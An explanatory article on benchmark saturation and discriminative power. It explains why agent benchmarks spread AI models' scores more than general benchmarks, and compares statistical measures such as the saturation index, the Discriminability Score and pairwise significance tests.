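# Benchmark saturation and discriminative power: why agent benchmarks separate AI models more than general benchmarks

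## What it means for a benchmark to separate models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of grading them, used to measure and compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every model they release, and safety teams use some of the same scores to judge whether a model has become capable of something dangerous. On many well-known benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and short coding problems, the leading models now score almost the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found this on nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Scores on agent benchmarks, where a model has to finish a task over many steps, are often much further apart, and people commonly take this to mean that agent benchmarks are better at separating models. Whether they are depends on the size of the error in each score as well as the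 gap between scores.

### Scores, tasks and harnesses

A benchmark score is the mean of the marks a grader gives a model on each task, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, so 480 right answers out of 500 make 96%. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often let it attempt every task several times and average over the attempts too. Either way, the score estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks.

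A general benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is a fixed set of questions. The model answers each one in a single response, which the grader marks right or wrong. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that the model completes by acting over several steps in an environment such as a terminal, a codebase or a browser. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model receives a real bug report from a software project and has to change the code so that the failing tests pass and the others keep passing.

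The grading differs too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agent tasks are usually graded on the state of the environment at the end. If the task is to book a flight, the grader looks for a reservation in the database, whatever the model has told the customer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this makes agent benchmarks harder to build, because the outcome may be a program, an edited file or free text, and many different outcomes can be correct.

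A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, relays its actions to the environment and manages how much of the history it sees at each step. Some papers call this a "scaffold", and Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out the tasks and grades them. An agent benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5% with one harness and 64.7% with another.

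### Five models and two tests

Suppose five models, A to E, take a general benchmark of 500 questions and an agent benchmark of 100 tasks, attempting each question and task once. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | General test (500 questions) | Standard error | Agent test (100 tasks) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.0% | 0.6 | 60% | 4.9 |
| B | 97.6% | 0.7 | 54% | 5.0 |
| C | 97.0% | 0.8 | 47% | 5.0 |
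| D | 96.4% | 0.8 | 41% | 4.9 |
| E | 96.0% | 0.9 | 35% | 4.8 |

The spread, or difference in scores, from model A to model E is 2 percentage points on the general test and 25 points on the agent test.

Real results can look like this, though less neatly. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report accompanying the release) compares five models. Their scores ranged from 89.5% to 91.8% on MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice exam, and from 51.0% to 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the same models were within 1.3 points of one another on the telecom part of τ²-bench, an agent benchmark that simulates customer support, and ranged from 13.6% to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a general benchmark of grid puzzles.

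Some researchers measure only the spread of scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)*, for example, defines a benchmark's discriminability as the standard deviation of the scores of models from the same period. By that measure, the invented agent test's discriminability is about twelve times that of the other test. The measure doesn't account for how far the scores would have moved by chance.

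### The error in a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would have been slightly easier or harder for a given model, so its score would have been slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, from both the sampling of questions and differences between runs of the model.

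When every mark is 0 or 1, the standard error needs only the score and the number of tasks. A mark that equals 1 with probability $s$ has a variance of $s(1-s)$. Averaging $n$ independent marks divides the variance by $n$, and taking the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For Model A on the general test, this gives $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02 / 500}$, or about 0.6 percentage points. On the agent test, it gives $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40 / 100}$, or 4.9 points. The agent test is noisier because it has fewer tasks and because its scores are in the middle of the scale, where $s(1-s)$ is largest. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks.

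*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The standard error of the first score is 5 points, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, because a different set of 100 questions could easily have reversed the order.

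Comparing two models means looking at the error of the difference between their scores, which is larger than the error of either score because both can be off:

$$SE_{A-E} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_E^2}$$

By convention, researchers treat a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. On the general test, the standard error of the difference between A and E is 1.1 points, and their 2-point gap is 1.9 times that, just below the threshold. On the agent test, the standard error is 6.8 points, and the 25-point gap is 3.7 times that. By this measure, the agent test separates A from E about twice as well as the general test, although the gap in points is about twelve times as large.

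The result also depends on the number of tasks. With 20 agent tasks instead of 100, and the same scores of 60% and 35%, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, slightly less than the general test's. With 5,000 questions in the general test, its 2-point gap would be 5.9 standard errors, well above that of the 100-task agent test. Neither benchmark's spread changes in these cases, so discriminative power, meaning how reliably a benchmark distinguishes models of different ability, has to be defined as spread relative to standard error.

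A test can also have a large gap between first and last place but reveal little about the models in between. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, only three (A and D, A and E, B and E) differ by more than 1.96 standard errors on the agent test, and none do on the general test.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the formula for the difference is meant for two models that answered separate draws of questions, and here both answered the same ones. If the models tend to do badly on the same questions, part of the luck of the draw affects both alike and cancels out when a researcher compares them question by question. Miller gives the correction, which depends on the correlation between the two models' scores on each question. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap between A and E rises to 2.6 standard errors on the general test and 5.2 on the agent test, so the general test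 would then separate those two models. Anyone who has only the published averages cannot make this correction. The figures can also be too optimistic, because questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error.

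### Ceilings and floors

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can get in practice, which is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty. If the answer key for the general test were wrong on 10 of its 500 questions, a perfect model would score 98%, the score Model A already has. The floor is the lowest score a model is likely to get in practice. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that is about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

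Agent benchmarks can also have high floors, and these are less obvious. The airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow to be changed. Zhu and colleagues found that a trivial agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks and scored 38% overall, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. Equal scores at a ceiling or floor are not evidence of equal ability, because models of quite different ability get the same score there.

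Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the top models and are close to the ceiling, and stagnant when the scores are just as hard to distinguish but well below the ceiling. The difference affects what the benchmark's owners should do. A saturated benchmark can measure little more at the top, so they have to make it harder or replace it. A stagnant one, on which five models all scored around 30%, for example, might begin to separate models again after an advance in training, or after its owners repaired an unreliable grader. Akhtar and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, since good estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare. They also stress that saturation is not bad in itself, because it may mean that the models have mastered the task, if the test was sound.

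### Ranking, tracking and safety thresholds

How much a loss of separation matters depends on what people use the benchmark for. Someone choosing between two models needs a ranking, which requires the gap between their scores to exceed the error of the difference. The choice is usually between top models, whose scores tend to be close. In the example, A leads B by 6 points on the agent test, but the error of the difference is 7 points, so the test doesn't reliably rank them. The models also have to be tested under comparable conditions. Changing the harness shifted GPT-5.2-Codex's score by 7 points, which would be enough to reverse the order of A and B.

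Tracking progress over time means comparing this year's models with last year's, and the gap is often huge. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a single year, a gain many times the standard error of a 500-task test. Yet by February 2026 the three best models in Anthropic's comparison were within one point of each other, so the benchmark was of little use for ranking the leaders. Tracking progress requires that the tasks and grading stay the same and that scores have room to rise. As scores approach the ceiling, large improvements in a model produce only small improvements in its score. For a similar reason, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5, because its one-response coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks.

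Safety teams often have no interest in ranking at all. They want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of ability at which its developer must add safeguards or hold it back, and for this a test has to separate the model from the threshold and not from its rivals. Suppose that experts set the danger line on the invented agent test at 65%. The line is a fixed number with no sampling error, so only the model's own standard error counts. Model A, at 60%, is one standard error below the line, which is far too close to rule out that its true ability is above it. The test separates A from E convincingly and still fails at this job. If all five models had scored 35%, on the other hand, the test would be useless for ranking, but every one of them would be about six standard errors below the line. (Whether 65% on the test really corresponds to danger is a separate question, and usually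 a harder one.)

Ranking models fairly requires comparable harnesses, but a threshold test needs the best harness anyone might plausibly use, or it will understate the danger. On one of its automated research tests, Anthropic found that an experimental harness more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance.

Opus 4.6 also shows how a threshold test can stop being informative. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic used benchmark tasks as early proxies, so that a low score would rule the ability out. Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough that the benchmarks could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic turned to qualitative judgement and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR,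 an independent organisation that tests frontier models, the conclusion rested mainly on the survey because the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests. A score that reaches the threshold on a saturated test is also hard to interpret. In September 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company described the evaluation as apparently saturated.

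A test can rank models well but fail to place them relative to a threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, so the tasks could still separate the two to some extent. But METR could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. Similarly, in November METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was uncertain whether it could fully automate AI research and development, and could say only that this was unlikely.

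A benchmark can also be informative without separating models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and compared their work with the standard the group expects of its own employees. None of the six met it, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capabilities index. That finding would have been just as informative if all six had scored the same.

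## How to measure whether a benchmark still separates models

One can check whether a benchmark separates two models by dividing the gap between their scores by the standard error of that gap. But a leaderboard may list dozens of models, and someone deciding which benchmarks to keep wants one number for each benchmark. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which can give very different results, partly because they measure different things and partly because some ignore the error in the scores or handle it oddly.

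### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index so that anyone could compute it from a public leaderboard, without a human baseline or an outside estimate of the ceiling. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, shows how it works.

1. Take the five highest scores. On the leaderboard the team used, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2%, and the fifth score was 98.2%, so the gap is 1 percentage point.
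2. Shrink the number of questions, $n$, to a smaller "effective" number, $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$. The default exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5, which means taking the square root, so 500 questions become 22.4.
3. Compute the standard error of the gap between the first score, $s_1$, and the fifth, $s_5$, as if the test had only that many questions:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0079 + 0.0177}{22.4}} = 0.034$$

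4. Divide the gap by this error to get $R = 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30$.
5. Convert $R$ to a number between 0 and 1 with $S = \exp(-R^2)$, which gives 0.92.

An index of 1 means the first and fifth scores are identical, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low saturation (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). MATH-500 is in the very high bin.

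Step 2 is unusual because it replaces the number of questions, $n$, with its square root. The team did this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so with the real numbers the largest tests would have tiny errors and would almost never count as saturated. But a large test does have a smaller error, which is the main reason for building one. A better argument for shrinking $n$ is that some questions are related. Miller found that the standard error on DROP tripled when this was taken into account, which is equivalent to dividing the number of questions by nine. The square root instead divides $n$ by 22 for a 500-question test and by 100 for a 10,000-question test, however closely related the questions are.

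The choice matters a lot. The table below shows $R$ and the index recomputed with the real number of questions ($\alpha = 1$) for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as worked examples. The five are MATH-500; LiveBench, a mixed test with regularly updated questions; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions.

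| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | $R$, square root of $n$ | Index | $R$, real $n$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | under 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | under 0.0001 |

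All five benchmarks change bins but stay in the same order. With the same scores, MATH-500 goes from very high saturation to low, and LiveCodeBench goes from high to very low.

The team's sensitivity analysis shows the same pattern across all 60 benchmarks. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 largely preserves the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of them (18%) stay in the same bin. With an exponent of 0, which ignores test size, 23% do. Even using the top three models instead of the top five moves about half of the benchmarks to another bin. Akhtar and colleagues emphasise that the ranking is stable and that most moves are between neighbouring bins, though three of the five benchmarks in the table move further. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how compressed the top scores are on different benchmarks, but a label such as "high saturation" on a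 single benchmark means little unless the exponent is given.

The bins are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own significance test, which treats the top models as statistically alike unless the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An $R$ of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so the test finds no significant difference between the first and fifth models on any benchmark with a higher index, including nearly all of those in the "low saturation" bin. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has an $R$ of only 1.23, yet Akhtar and colleagues describe it as retaining strong discriminative power. Their description is right, because the gap is 8.7 standard errors when calculated with the benchmark's actual 2,500 questions, but it doesn't follow from the index. They also write that the spread on TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, although by their own figures the gap is 6.7 points and its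 standard error is 8.6.

MATH-500 has the reverse problem. With the real $n$, its index falls into the low-saturation bin, but its $R$ of 1.40 is still below the 1.96 threshold. The benchmark therefore doesn't separate its first model from its fifth with either exponent, even though its saturation label changes. To judge a single benchmark, reporting $R$ with the real number of questions and comparing it with 1.96 is more informative than reporting the index.

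Even 1.96 is a lenient line here, because the gap is between the highest and lowest of five scores, not between two models chosen in advance. Suppose that five equally good models each answered a separate draw of questions. The gap between the luckiest and the unluckiest would average about 1.6 standard errors, and it would exceed 1.96 about 29% of the time. (In practice the models answer the same questions, which cancels some of the luck and works in the other direction.)

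Finally, a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation, because the formula has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score in its place, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples even though its top scores are around 79%, and they suggest that this is stagnation.

Other researchers have adopted the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) keeps the default exponent of 0.5 and five bins, reuses the data, and adds seven writing benchmarks. Judge models usually grade writing. Akhtar and colleagues caution that judge-based scores need their own error estimate, because the formula in step 3 is for accuracy-like scores averaged over a fixed set of questions.

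### The study of 60 benchmarks

To find out which benchmarks saturate, the team reviewed 61 model cards and technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 190 benchmarks used in these reports, the team kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard. It then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, question format and whether its test data were public, among other properties. The final 60 benchmarks are between one month and nine and a half years old. Most are general benchmarks, but a few, such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, are agent benchmarks.

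Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The index's problems also affect this count. Using the real number of questions would lower every benchmark's index, so fewer than 29 might qualify. But the cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of only 0.6 standard errors, and with the team's default exponent, the 1.96 test would classify many more as saturated. "Nearly half" fairly summarizes how compressed the top scores are by one convention, but it doesn't measure how many benchmarks have stopped working.

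The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the index from all the recorded properties together. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so.

The association with size is partly built in, because $n$ is in the formula. If the scores stay the same, $R$ grows with the fourth root of the number of questions. A version of MATH-500 with 8,000 questions and the same top scores would have an $R$ of 0.59 and an index of 0.71, down from 0.92. Some of the association may still be real, but testing that would require relating test size to the raw gap between the top scores, because the index already depends on size.

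The evidence on age is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, and the mean index goes from 0.51 to 0.52 to 0.60 across the three age groups. That trend was not statistically significant on its own. The regression, which adjusts for the other properties, gives stronger evidence of a link with age. It explains 88% of the variation in the index, but that figure describes its fit to these 60 benchmarks, not its ability to predict new ones. Akhtar and colleagues think that repeated exposure compresses scores, as developers optimise against the same fixed test year after year, but they acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause. A simpler explanation may be that old benchmarks were written to challenge much weaker models.

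Several properties that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation had no clear effect, most strikingly keeping the test questions private. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "myth busting" and state that they have no protective effect once the general character of the questions is known. But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Even if privacy halved the rate of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study found no evidence of protection, but with only four private benchmarks it was unlikely to detect any unless the effect was very large.

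The result for question format is based on more data. The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended answers were of similar age and similarly saturated. So switching from multiple choice to free text doesn't seem to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49, and the team attributes most of the difference to age. Benchmarks with a known flaw, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data, were more saturated, but they were also much older.

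The only hopeful result is that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. Some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after long exposure. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the two groups differed considerably in age and few benchmarks remain after matching by age.

### The Discriminability Score

The saturation index covers only the top of a leaderboard. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, proposed a measure that covers every model tested, the Discriminability Score:

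$$DS = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}} \cdot \sqrt{p}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, $\bar{s}$ is their mean, and $p$ is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 percentage points. The paper suggests that a benchmark discriminates well if the formula gives a value above 0.4, and very little if the value is below 0.2.

They tested 11 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. AIME 2024, a set of problems from a US high-school mathematics competition, had one of the highest Discriminability Scores, at 0.74. MATH-500 had a score of 0.16, which they attribute to a possible ceiling effect. But the models scored between 49% and 87% on MATH-500, which does not look like a ceiling effect, and between 0% and 53% on AIME.

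When each range is divided by its standard error, MATH-500 separates the best and worst models in this group more than twice as clearly as AIME 2024, although its Discriminability Score is less than a quarter of AIME's. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so the 38-point difference between the best and worst models has a standard error of 2.7 points, which makes it 14 standard errors wide. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a score of 53% has a standard error of 9 points, and the 53-point difference is about 6 standard errors wide. Even 6 is an overestimate, because the usual formula gives the worst model's score of 0% a standard error of zero.

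Two features of the formula produce this result. The first is that it doesn't include the number of questions. The 2-point threshold in $p$, which looks like an allowance for noise, is the same for every benchmark. On MATH-500, 2 points is 10 questions, but on AIME a single question is 3.3 points, so one lucky answer is enough to make two models count as different.

The other is the division by the mean, which gives higher scores to benchmarks on which every model does badly. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in long conversations, ran nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven benchmarks. Scores ranged from 60% to 81% on MathChat, a set of mathematical dialogues, and from 26% to 45% on MemoryCode, which tests whether a model remembers coding instructions over a long history. The spreads are almost equal, at 20 and 19 points, but the Discriminability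 Scores are 0.08 and 0.19. Most of the difference comes from the means, which are 73% and 36%. MathChat has over 5,000 dialogues, so a 20-point spread is far larger than any plausible sampling error, yet the suggested cut-offs would class the benchmark as barely able to discriminate. They would class MemoryCode the same way, though *UniDial-EvalKit* describes it as strongly discriminating.

Dividing by the mean also makes the result depend on whether a leaderboard lists successes or failures. If three models score 90%, 94% and 98%, the Discriminability Score is 0.04. If the leaderboard instead lists the error rates for the same answers, 10%, 6% and 2%, the Discriminability Score is 0.67.

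A benchmark's discriminative power depends on the models being compared. MATH-500, for example, has proved nearly useless for separating the leading models of 2025 but very good at separating small open ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In "ceiling saturation", the best two or three models score around 95% or more. In "discriminative saturation", most models score above 90%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. A school exam, similarly, still works if a few students get full marks. Their argument is reasonable if the purpose is to place a wide range of models, but a benchmark with ceiling saturation doesn't help someone choose between the best two.

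To measure the spread across a whole group, Arkoudas and Batzoglou use an index based on the Gini mean difference, which is the average gap over all pairs of models. They compare three models on MATH-500 and on one of their own tasks, writing short logical proofs. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 score 87.6%, 91.0% and 91.5% on MATH-500, and 35%, 94% and 49% on the proofs. The average gap is 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 39 points on the proof task. The leader changes as well: DeepSeek is half a point ahead on MATH-500, while Gemini is 45 points ahead on the proofs. An average gap in points is easier to interpret than a Discriminability Score and doesn't favour low means, but it leaves out the measurement error too. (The same paper also uses item response curves, which model how the chance of success on each task rises with a model's ability.)

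### Counting the pairs a benchmark can separate

A more direct approach is to test whether the difference between each pair of models is larger than chance would explain, and report the share of pairs that pass. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of this for language models, called "Separability with Confidence", in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They developed it while building Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge model compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. They estimated a confidence interval for each score by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the judge's verdicts at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score. They did this 100 times to see how much the score moved. Two models count as separated if their 95% intervals do not overlap.

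Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 leading models of April 2024, while MT-Bench, an older and smaller set of chat questions, separated 22.6%. Those models have since been replaced, but the share of pairs separated is still used as a measure because it is easy to understand and accounts for measurement error.

Requiring two models' 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between their scores directly. When both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only if the gap is more than about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, whereas a direct test requires 1.96 times. The gap therefore has to be about 40% larger. On the invented 100-task agent test, a direct test separates three of the ten pairs among Models A to E, but the overlap rule separates only A and E, because the intervals of the other two pairs overlap by a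 fraction of a point. "Separability" may therefore refer to different criteria in different papers.

If the results for each task are available, a paired test can separate more models with the same data. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses a paired test called McNemar's test on a benchmark of 280 chains drawn from 140 software projects. Each chain is 20 requests that a coding agent has to complete in a row, each building on the last. The test ignores the chains on which two models had the same result and checks whether the rest divide evenly between them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.8% of the chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 60.7%. There were 38 chains that only Opus 5.5 completed and 21 that only Opus 5 completed. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the test separates them. A test that uses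 only the two totals puts the probability at 16%, which is too high to separate them.

In a paired test, a smaller gap can be statistically significant when a larger one is not. In the same data, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 by 5.4 points and Kimi K3 by 5.7 points, but only its lead over GPT-5.6 is significant under McNemar's test. The two OpenAI models tend to succeed and fail on the same chains, which reduces the noise in their comparison.

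Cuadron and Gupta also tested two rival coding benchmarks, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench. Both had published only totals, so the table uses the unpaired test throughout. SlopCodeBench has two rows because it scores the same work in two ways.

| Benchmark | Models | Range of scores | All pairs separated | Neighbours in the ranking | Pairs in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 15 | 1.3–13.4% | 9 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
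| SlopCodeBench, strict | 15 | 2.0–14.8% | 27 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| SlopCodeBench, isolated | 15 | 4.1–28.1% | 46 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| BOBA-Bench | 10 | 38.2–66.8% | 20 of 45 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 10 |

With the paired test, BOBA-Bench's figures rise to 26 of 45 pairs, 3 of 9 neighbours and 7 of 10 pairs in the top five. The comparison comes from BOBA-Bench itself, and each benchmark tested different models, so it doesn't rank the four rows fairly. It does show why the share of all pairs separated is not enough on its own. On the isolated scoring, SlopCodeBench separates 44% of its pairs, about the same as BOBA-Bench in the unpaired test, but all of those pairs are some distance apart in the ranking, and none are within its top five.

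The share of all model pairs that a benchmark separates is also easy to raise by adding a few very weak models, since nearly any test can separate them from the rest. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports two figures that are harder to inflate this way: the share of neighbouring pairs with non-overlapping intervals and the number of models statistically tied with the leader. It also reports interval width as a percentage of the spread, which is close to the inverse of the saturation index's $R$.

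When many pairs of models are tested, some will appear separated by chance. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on current Australian clinical policy, compares 28 models, which makes 378 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a statistical test with a one-in-twenty error rate would still separate about 19 of those pairs. *AusClinBench* therefore applies a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each pair as the number of pairs grows. The corrected paired tests separated 154 pairs, and the overlap rule separated 155.

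Neither method separated any two of the five highest-scoring models served through an API, although their scores ranged from 92.7% to 82.2%. With only about 136 questions, that 10.5-point gap is 2.6 standard errors. It would pass an uncorrected test if someone had picked those two models in advance, but it fails after correcting for all 378 comparisons. On BOBA-Bench, the correction would reduce the number of separated pairs from 26 to 17, and the leader would no longer be separated from the runner-up.

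The share of model pairs that a benchmark separates does not show whether it ranks them in the right order. Li and colleagues drew 250 requests at random from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT and had a judge model grade the answers. This benchmark confidently separated 75.6% of the model pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.46 with the ranking from human votes. A set of 250 requests that they had selected for quality separated 86.7% and had a correlation of 0.92. Li and colleagues therefore also report a score that adds a point for each pair that the benchmark and the human votes both separate in the same order, and subtracts one for each pair they separate in opposite orders.

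### Signal and noise during training

Developers also use benchmarks to choose training data, long before a model is on any leaderboard. They often train a small model on each of two datasets and keep the data that produced the better one, because doing this at full size would cost too much. This works only if the small models rank in the same order as large models trained on the same data would. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) call the share of pairs ranked the same way at both sizes "decision accuracy", and look for a way to predict it with little compute.

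They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. For the noise, they use the fact that a model's score wobbles from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) to the next. The noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints, again divided by the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is one over the other:

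$$SNR = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{\sigma_{\text{checkpoints}} \,/\, \bar{m}_{\text{checkpoints}}}$$

The ratio's numerator and denominator are each divided by a mean score, so the means roughly cancel. Unlike the Discriminability Score, the ratio therefore doesn't favour low-scoring benchmarks.

The team tested the measure on models trained on 25 different datasets, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79. Two benchmarks show why both matter. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, noise is low, but the models' scores are also very close together. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models' scores are further apart, but a single model's score varied over a range of 1.7 points in its last 30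 checkpoints.

Researchers can also use the ratio to find weak parts of a benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers dozens of subjects. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios, the smaller test had a higher ratio than the full one, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points better. Earlier work had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and half of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. So adding bad questions does not always help.

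Changing a test's scoring method can have a larger effect. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Small models fail most of these problems, so their right-or-wrong scores are nearly the same even when the models differ in ability.

This noise comes from changes in the model during training and leaves out the chance selection of test questions, which the standard error of a benchmark score measures. The two can differ considerably. Heineman and colleagues point to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the statistical error is small but scores move a lot between checkpoints. The standard error is what matters when comparing two finished models, because they no longer change. Outsiders usually couldn't compute the ratio for a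 commercial model anyway, since developers rarely release its checkpoints.

### Which measure to use

| Question | Suitable measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the benchmark still separate the leading models, judging from published scores? | Gap between first and fifth, divided by its standard error with the real number of tasks | The models in between; the benefit of pairing |
| Which of many benchmarks have the most compressed top scores? | Saturation index, for ranking benchmarks only | The difference between saturation and stagnation |
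| Which models can a leaderboard put in order? | Share of pairs separated by paired tests, given separately for neighbours and the top five | Whether the order is right |
| How widely do the scores of a varied group of models differ? | Average gap between pairs, or the Discriminability Score if the benchmarks have similar means | Measurement error |
| Will the result of a small training experiment hold for larger models? | Signal-to-noise ratio | The luck of which questions are on the test |

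## Why scores on general benchmarks bunch together

The measures in the previous section can show that the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, but not why. There are several possible causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the models have mastered the task, the benchmark's owners need harder questions, and if the answer key is wrong, they need to correct it. If the models really are about equally good, the benchmark doesn't need fixing.

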